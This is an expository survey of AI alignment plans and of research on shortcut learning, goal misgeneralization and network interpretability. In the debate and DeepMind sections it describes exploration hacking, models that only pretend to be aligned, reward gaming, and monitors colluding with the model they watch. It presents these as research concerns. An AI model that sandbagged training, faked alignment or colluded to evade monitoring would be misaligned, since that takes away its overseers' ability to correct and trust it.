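Leike and colleagues support this ambition with a short proof. Let H be the set of histories, or complete records of what an agent observed and did, in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, there is a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. An agent that maximized this reward perfectly would always behave as intended. The proof establishes that a suitable reward function exists, but not that feedback would lead a network to it. Leike and colleagues list further conditions that would have to hold. The reward model must be able to represent the function, learn it from a feasible amount of data given its inductive biases, and generalize. The agent must then behave closely enough to what was intended.

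The reward model has to transfer well enough to score situations that the agent has never reached, so that the agent can avoid disasters without first causing one. The paper also makes a larger claim about the agent's goal, that anyone who understands the reward function knows "what the agent is optimizing for". This claim is false wherever there is what the paper calls a "reward-result gap", a difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent seems to pursue, judging by its behaviour.

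For tasks too hard for a person to judge, Leike and colleagues propose that each trained agent help the user evaluate the next one. They argue, as in a proof by induction, that the whole chain is aligned if each round yields an aligned agent and errors do not build up. They call it an open question whether errors build up, and they describe reward gaming as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also caution against reading the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

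### Debate

Debate addresses tasks that are too hard for people to judge. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. A related method, iterated amplification, builds a training signal for hard questions by combining answers to easier ones.

Buhl and colleagues describe what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system to do AI research inside a company. In their version of debate, a "prover" breaks an argument into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each claim a probability. The researchers hope the models will "converge towards equilibrium and therefore towards honesty". At equilibrium, neither side could raise its expected reward by changing its strategy.

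The inference marked by "therefore" depends on a long argument. Since nobody can check the answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges assess them all. M would take far too long to run. The developer has to show that debate at equilibrium gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

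Whether M's answers are true depends heavily on the judges. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but mistakes the judges share would favour saying what these judges will accept over telling the truth. A false argument might also use one word in two senses in different branches. A judge who sees only the end of a single branch could miss the switch, and prover-estimator debate has no defence against it.

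The plan requires less of training than the word "honesty" suggests. After deployment, developers continue to run debate on every answer and retrain the system on the results. New inputs therefore become training inputs, so the plan mostly requires the system to perform well on training inputs, with an error rate that stays below some small number ε.

This is good enough only where a few errors can do little harm. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do and k the number of decisions before the next retraining. The product ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. If ρ is $1,000 and k is 50, the system could do up to $50,000 of damage before retraining had any effect. If one error could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that a developer would then need a guarantee against models that only pretend to be aligned, which is much harder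 to give.

They also acknowledge that they do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain arguments so that training does not reinforce them. They call their belief that this is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for its evidence blank. They leave another blank for the claim that small changes in the probabilities fed into M would not change its answers. In the experiments they cite, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but had not yet done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case for a system's alignment on this basis.

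### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, has a model reason about written safety rules before it answers. Shah and colleagues describe it in one sentence as using extra computation when the model answers "to reason about safety specifications" and check them against the task.

The method works only if the model reaches its answer through its reasoning about the rules, and a correct paragraph about the rules does not show that it did. The model could instead settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that cites the rules. Changing a rule, or altering the reasoning halfway through, and seeing whether the answer changes would help distinguish these cases. Shah and colleagues hope interpretability can be used to test whether a model's explanation of an answer matches its internal reasoning, but they wrote in 2025 that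 the field had not yet made such uses possible. Alignment midtraining, which trains a model on documents about desired values, needs a similar link between what a model can recite and what it does.

### Google DeepMind's 2025 plan

The plan by Shah and colleagues is the broadest of the four. They would first obtain good oversight, mainly through debate, and then "use this signal to build an AI system that behaves well". This claim is about behaviour, so transfer would be enough to satisfy it. Elsewhere they say they want a model "pursuing the goal that we intend". That claim is stronger, and it is not obvious that their techniques can support it.

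Their main technique for extending good behaviour beyond the usual training inputs is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. These inputs can serve as separating cases, so they are the right sort of data to collect, but developers cannot produce all of them. Shah and colleagues repeat an example from Paul Christiano in which a model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of a certain very large number. The model can easily check the factors, but the developers cannot find them and so cannot write the input. One possible remedy is to alter the network's internal activity so that the model proceeds as if it had seen the factors. Developers would have to do this without also making the model treat the bad action as something the developers want.

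Anyone who predicts a system's behavior from its training also has to account for goal misgeneralization, in which a capable system pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues write that "it is unclear how to demonstrate sufficient coverage" of the situations a deployed system might encounter. They also say researchers do not understand inductive biases well enough to design ones that guarantee the right generalization.

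Shah and colleagues add a second line of defence to training by treating the model as an untrusted insider. Developers limit its access and have other AI systems monitor it, so a false claim about what training teaches need not lead to disaster. The monitor is usually a trained model too, and it might collude with the model it watches. Shah and colleagues point out that a colluding monitor would have to stay silent reliably, because flagging even half of the bad actions would probably expose the other model. Developers can therefore test a monitor by checking that it flags realistic examples of misbehaviour.

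### Do these plans skip the hard part?

In another 2022 essay, Soares goes through a series of alignment plans and complains that most of them rely on the hard part already being solved. In a typical reply, to a proposal for truthful AI, Soares agrees that truthfulness would be a fine property but asks "how do you get it in there?" and how it would stay there as the system became more capable. Soares presents the plans as imaginary dialogues and warns that they may misrepresent the people involved.

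Soares thinks the hard part comes when a system starts to perform well far outside its training, as humans did when they went from gathering food to landing on the moon. Soares expects the system's abilities to carry over and its good behaviour to break down, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards what its developers intended. Soares adds that nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue even diamonds, which are just carbon atoms in a certain lattice, and that truth is much harder to specify.

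Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge have answered that this account is too vague to test a plan against. They write down a specific algorithm, look for a specific way of thinking that would defeat it, such as a long chain of valid deductions or continued learning after deployment, and try to repair the failure. They think existing plans already fail for concrete reasons like these, and they know of no plan that survives every concrete objection and fails only because of a sudden leap in ability. Critics reply that a problem can be real before anyone can state it precisely, and that stating it may be most of the work of solving it.

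The two 2025 plans state the disputed assumption explicitly. Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will not jump far ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually, and they leave new risks from superintelligence for later work. Buhl and colleagues assume a system that is not extremely superhuman. If Soares is right that abilities will leap ahead, both plans lose a premise they need.

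The forecast that good behaviour will turn out to be shallow is itself a claim about training, and its main support is a comparison with natural selection. Soares acknowledges that people have already seen most of the advance evidence the forecast predicts, so those who doubt it now may keep doubting it until too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as could very capable systems that arrive without such a break, but Soares names few other observations that would count against the forecast, which makes it hard to audit.

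## What do systems learn when a shortcut earns the same score?

When researchers test a system on separating cases to see whether it has learned the intended concept, they often find that it has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions, such as real-world use. They sort the rules a network might learn by where each one works. Some rules fail even on the training data, and others fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on out-of-distribution data, where the intended rule still works.

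"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives as its simplest example a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons were in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves. A convolutional network, which is designed to respond to a pattern wherever it appears, could not have taken this shortcut. Animals also take shortcuts. Rats in one experiment seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour on the walls of a maze, but they were smelling the paint.

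Researchers usually look for shortcuts where they already suspect one, and some build their training data to contain one. A list of such cases shows that the step from "we train on X" to "the model learns Y" can fail, but not how often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limitation of their own examples, many of which they designed to go wrong. They suggest measuring the rate by listing features that stayed fixed throughout training, changing them at test time, and counting how many changes cause a failure.

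### Chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If the network had learned what pneumonia looks like, it should have done about as well on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Guessing would give 0.5.

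Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so a model that ignored the lungs and ranked X-rays only by where they came from would reach an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital system. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on a patient to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

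Zech and colleagues then built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital system and varied only how common pneumonia was. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. When both rates were 5%, the AUC fell to 0.739 at the training hospitals and rose to 0.732 in Indiana, nearly closing the gap. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what we would expect if the network trained on unequal rates had partly learned to recognize hospitals.

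Some early COVID-19 detectors were trained on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

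Testing a network at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as old ones, and either might be correlated with infection at both. Zech and colleagues worry that a detector for collapsed lungs might learn to spot the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. It could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A separating test therefore has to target a particular rival concept, and passing it doesn't rule out the others.

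This problem persisted after the pandemic's first wave of models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically usable models, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect specific shortcuts in a dataset. These networks showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

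Language models can also learn to rely on shortcuts in diagnosis. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for written case histories. Some histories came with an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time in training. The model's accuracy was 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one. Training it with an instruction to treat suggestions only as hypotheses raised accuracy with misleading suggestions to 43.7%, but an instruction that also described the mistake to avoid lowered it to 20.7%, about chance. The test prompts contained neither instruction.

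### Word overlap

Researchers have used one test of language models since 2019, so they can check whether larger models still take the same shortcut. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained four models on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. BERT, the best known of them, scored 84% on ordinary test pairs.

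A model that had learned the task should recognize that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but one that answers "implied" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first will get this wrong. McCoy and colleagues generated thousands of such pairs for a test called HANS. The models mostly scored below 10% on pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and the object. Ordinary people found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was about the same whether or not the first sentence implied the second, so they were probably not using the overlap rule.

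Of the training pairs to which the overlap rule applied, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it. But 133 of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, so a model could handle them with an extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on the ordinary test did not fall. To check whether the models had only memorized sentence patterns, the researchers left some patterns out of the added pairs. BERT handled several of the omitted patterns correctly. But with passive sentences, it seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence does imply the second, probably because the added pairs still included many in which it does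 not.

BERT still fails the test. *UNMASK* (2026) reports average scores of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of pair where overlap misleads. One correction method raised them to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. Larger models do better. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Llama scored 92.0% on ordinary pairs and 39.2% on the misleading ones, and Qwen scored 92.8% and 45.1%. Both scored at least 99% when overlap gave the right answer, so they were still relying on the shortcut. These models are small by 2026 standards, and their scores are weak evidence about the leading models.

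There is also evidence from inside newer models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal activity that different sentences produce in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to represent meaning. Sentences that shared words but differed in meaning often produced more similar activity than true paraphrases did. The two specialized models separated them almost perfectly when the sentences named different things, but struggled when only a colour, a size or the relation between two objects had changed. This is weaker evidence about the shortcut than HANS, because a model can have overlapping internal representations and still answer correctly.

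Gao and colleagues also tried to steer a model towards the intended rule without giving it any separating cases. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 sums such as "8, 12 → 10", which fit both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". After ordinary training, the model followed the first rule on 65.3% of separating cases and the second on 34.7%. The researchers then used this loss instead:

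L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

Here L₀ is the usual error on the training answers, L₊ is the error when the prompt also says which number to use, and L₋ is the error when the prompt says to use the other number. The constants λ and γ set the strength of each term. Lowering L makes the training answers more likely alongside the right instruction and less likely alongside the wrong one. After this training, the model followed the first rule 96.3% of the time when that rule was intended, and the second rule 100% of the time when the second was intended, although the test prompts contained no instruction. Just adding the right instruction to the training prompts gave 54.2% and 51.6%. The method helped much less with word overlap, where it raised Llama's score on misleading pairs from 39.2% to 47.5%.

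### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. An agent that had learned to seek coins should also find one placed somewhere else. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

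Such an agent often runs into the coin by accident, so the share of levels in which it gets the coin can be misleading. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. When Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

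To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned a different concept from the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them.

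Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels separated it from the shortcut by placing it at random, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. As far as behaviour can show, training clearly taught the intended concept in these cases.

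But 2% is not a general rule. Models trained on MNLI learned the overlap rule even though about one in nine of the relevant pairs contradicted it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Even when they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. The amount of data a developer needs to separate the intended rule from its rival seems to depend on how strongly the network's inductive bias favours the rival.

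### Wrong goals under a correct reward

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. A correct reward distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward gaming.

Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to fail, but they also found one such failure in an existing system. Researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that visited them in that order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The trained agent could observe the penalty it received for each wrong sphere, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

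A large language model also made such errors. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3" after asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it often asked what 6 was before answering. Gopher dates from 2021, and Shah and colleagues did not establish how the problem changes as models grow.

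In another of their games, agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experience without monsters and switched to apples almost exactly as agents trained on the full 200 steps did.

Shah and colleagues define "goal misgeneralization" as behaviour in which a system is capable of the intended task in a new setting but acts as though it were doing a different one. They say this does not require an internal representation of a goal, though the term may seem to imply one. The experiments therefore show that the agents kept their skills in the new setting but did not use them for the intended task. Whether these agents pursue anything in a stronger sense depends on their internal workings.

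### A filter for violent stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to know whether training could make a system reliable enough to avoid even a single serious failure. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), its researchers trained a classifier to recognize story continuations in which someone is injured, and used it to filter the output of a story-writing model. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes the project in detail. The story-writing model was trained mostly on about 4,300 fan fiction stories about a teenage spy, and the filter accepted only continuations that the classifier gave less than a 0.8% chance of being violent.

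If the classifier had learned the intended concept, it should have caught injuries however strangely a writer described them. Contractors searched for injuries it missed, and Redwood retrained it on about 6,000 of their examples. Finding a new failure then took a contractor 26 minutes on average, up from 13. The failures that remained were odd. In one, the prompt was a gentle love scene, and the man's last words were about patrol vehicles and watercraft. His eyes exploded and he died instantly, but the classifier put the chance of violence at 0.10%.

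Astral Codex Ten suggests that the classifier was responding partly to genre, so text that looked like romance or advertising could hide a brief injury. In one batch of continuations about a nuclear bomb, only an author's note passed the filter, and people rarely get hurt in author's notes. But nobody established what rule the classifier had learned, and some of its errors have a simpler explanation. In one story, a crate would crush Jackie's legs unless she pressed a button before a timer ran out. The continuation said only that the timer ran out, and the classifier missed the injury. A model could have the right concept of injury and still make this mistake if it couldn't work out what happened to Jackie.

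Redwood also gave other explanations. It had retrained the classifier only four times, and because it asked contractors for the lowest possible scores, many submitted borderline cases instead of blatant ones. The project is therefore weak evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut. It better supports the claim that a determined person can still find failures after thousands of known ones have been corrected.

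### Reward models and the people who train them

Reward models can learn shortcuts too. If the people comparing answers tend to favour longer ones, or ones that agree with the user, length and agreement may predict their choices nearly as well as quality does. A developer could test for the length shortcut by padding an answer without adding information, and for the agreement shortcut by changing the user's stated opinion while keeping the answer the same. If the score changes much in either test, the reward model has probably learned something other than quality.

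A shortcut does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because training the chatbot involves searching for answers that score well, and this search tends to find answers that exploit the shortcut. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained to play Atari games did much the same.

It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot has misgeneralized or has learned exactly what it was rewarded for. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to give informative answers to everything. But OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. If so, the model learned what they rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the contractors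 had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

Wen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because they had an answer key. They could see that human feedback had made their model more convincing but hardly more accurate. Without the key, the rise in approval would have looked like a rise in accuracy.

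## What have researchers found inside networks trained on a known rule?

When researchers generate training data from a rule they know, they can compare that rule with what the network learned. Planetary orbits make a good test because two different accounts predict them well. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will go next. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun. Researchers can also use Newton's law to calculate things that the ellipses alone don't give, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

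Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Newton's laws generated every orbit, but the network received only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values a set of predictions accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

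If the network had been computing forces in order to predict positions, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to report them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to describe what it predicted. Newton's law is

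F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. On one sample of solar systems the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and on another it returned F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When the researchers gave the true masses, velocities and positions to a simple prediction method, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the test could be passed.

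Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no simple formula fits, so these formulas should not be taken as laws that the network had stored. Five unrelated formulas suggest that the network's predictions followed no simple law. Vafa and colleagues describe the formulas as the product of rules of thumb that work for one task and do not carry over to others.

### The inductive bias probe

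The force test covers one quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures what a network relies on when it learns something new from a little data. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the network's internal activity.

In their simplest example, a piece moves along a row of five squares. It starts on square 1, and each input is a list of moves: left, right or stay. The current square is the "state", since it determines which moves are legal next. The lists "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both end on square 3, so a network that had learned how the game works should treat them alike.

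To run the test, researchers give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists, and have it label new lists. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and calculate two measures:

respecting state = P(same label | same square)

distinguishing state = P(different labels | different squares)

Suppose, for illustration, that a network gives these labels after fine-tuning on four different sets:

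| List of moves | Ends on | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | square 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, left, right | square 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | square 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two lists that end on square 3 receive the same label in three sets out of four, so the network scores 0.75 out of 1 for respecting state. To score it for distinguishing state, we compare each of those lists with the one that ends on square 2. The labels differ in three of the eight comparisons, which gives 0.375. A perfect network would score about 0.5, because two squares will receive the same random label half the time. The test needs both measures because a network that labelled everything 0 would respect state perfectly but never distinguish it.

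Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. After training on the five-square game, the transformer always made a legal move its top prediction, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that reads one move at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In a version of the test for orbits, the transformer made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

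### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the transformer's failure to get from orbits to forces to the way it received positions, so the failure may not be inherent to general-purpose transformers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Before training, the network's internal vectors for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so it has to learn from data which bins are close together.

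Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and tried to read each bin's position off its vector with a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The fit had an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, and a network with a poor map of space cannot calculate distances accurately. The network might have stored a better map in a form that a linear probe cannot read, but Liu and colleagues showed that a good linear map is possible with other settings. In experiments on simple waves, they found that the error in the map followed

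1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

One remedy is to give the network coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When a network predicts a long path, each prediction becomes an input to the next, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tested.

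The improved network still did not appear to use Newton's law. It seemed to fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The network had access to up to 100 past positions, and linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the network to the two most recent positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

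The reason two positions are enough can be seen by writing Newton's account of motion in small time steps of length Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The acceleration, which comes from the force, bends the path. A network given only two positions can predict well by computing the acceleration, while one given a hundred can extend the curve those positions trace.

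All of these networks learned to predict a planet's next position from data that obeyed the same law. The format of the coordinates and how many past positions the network could use determined whether it learned a patchwork of rough rules, ellipses or forces. Networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the most accurate network in the hope of getting Newton's law would have got one that fits ellipses instead.

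Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem than Vafa and colleagues, with a single planet, a fixed sun and one time interval. Their evidence about forces also comes from linear probes, so it shows that force can be read from the network but not that the network uses it. They limited the history to two positions because they already knew that two are enough for Newton's law. Developers who want a model to learn honesty do not know which design choice would serve the same purpose.

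### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is a simpler task, and researchers have followed the computation from input to output. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, because they had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

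A table of memorized answers and the rule of addition fit the training pairs equally well, so this is another case of underspecification. In these experiments, a penalty on large weights helped the networks move from memorized answers to the general rule, and networks trained without such a penalty never did.

To work out how the successful networks added, Nanda and colleagues studied their weights and internal activity. They found that the networks place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The networks then combine the two angles using identities from trigonometry, such as

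cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock, 10 sits at 300° and 3 sits at 90°. The sum, 390°, is the same angle as 30°, which is where 1 sits. On a single circle, wrong answers close to the right one score almost as well, so the network they studied most closely adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k.

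The researchers checked this explanation by altering the network's internal activity. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to the circles reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures.

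Other networks seem to add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above the Clock and described a second method, the Pizza, in closely related networks trained on addition modulo 59. A network using the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the answer. The score for an answer c is

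|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor makes the method fail when a and b are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right. The full network used several circles that were weak on different pairs of numbers, and it got every sum right.

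Small design changes affected which method appeared. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the input. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, though wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Many networks used neither method, and only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

A perfect Clock and a perfect Pizza both get all 3,481 sums right, so no test of a network's answers could distinguish them. This hardly matters for modular addition, since a user can check every input.

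### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the other colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Non-linear probes could still recover the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. Linear probes did poorly, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

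Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. A linear probe that sorted squares into black, white and empty was at most 75.0% accurate, compared with 61.8% for guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. One that sorted them into "mine", "yours" and empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, was up to 99.6% accurate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.

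A probe can therefore fail because the network lacks the information, or because researchers have described the information in terms the network doesn't use. A more powerful probe can also mislead researchers by doing some of the computation itself. A non-linear probe identified black and white with up to 98.7% accuracy, but it may have worked out the colours from "mine or yours" and whose turn it was.

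An accurate linear probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. To test this, Nanda and colleagues altered the network's internal activity so that it would represent one player's disc as the other's. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it, so the network was using its record of the board to predict moves.

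The intervention does not show that the network always depends on its record of the board. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves before the first layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Changing the record still changed the network's predictions late in the game, though, with only 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms work in parallel, including simpler ones that are enough when few squares are empty.

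Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the inductive bias probe. Their Othello transformer made legal moves 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board, about the same as an untrained network (0.71). It did worse than the untrained network at distinguishing boards (0.62 against 0.84), and tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

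Learning Othello helped the transformer with some new tasks. After fine-tuning, it could tell whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never learned the game. The Othello results are compatible with one another because a network can use a record of the board to choose moves, as the intervention showed, without relying on that record when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Using the record to choose moves is "learning" in the sense of causal use, while relying on it for a new task is a form of transfer.

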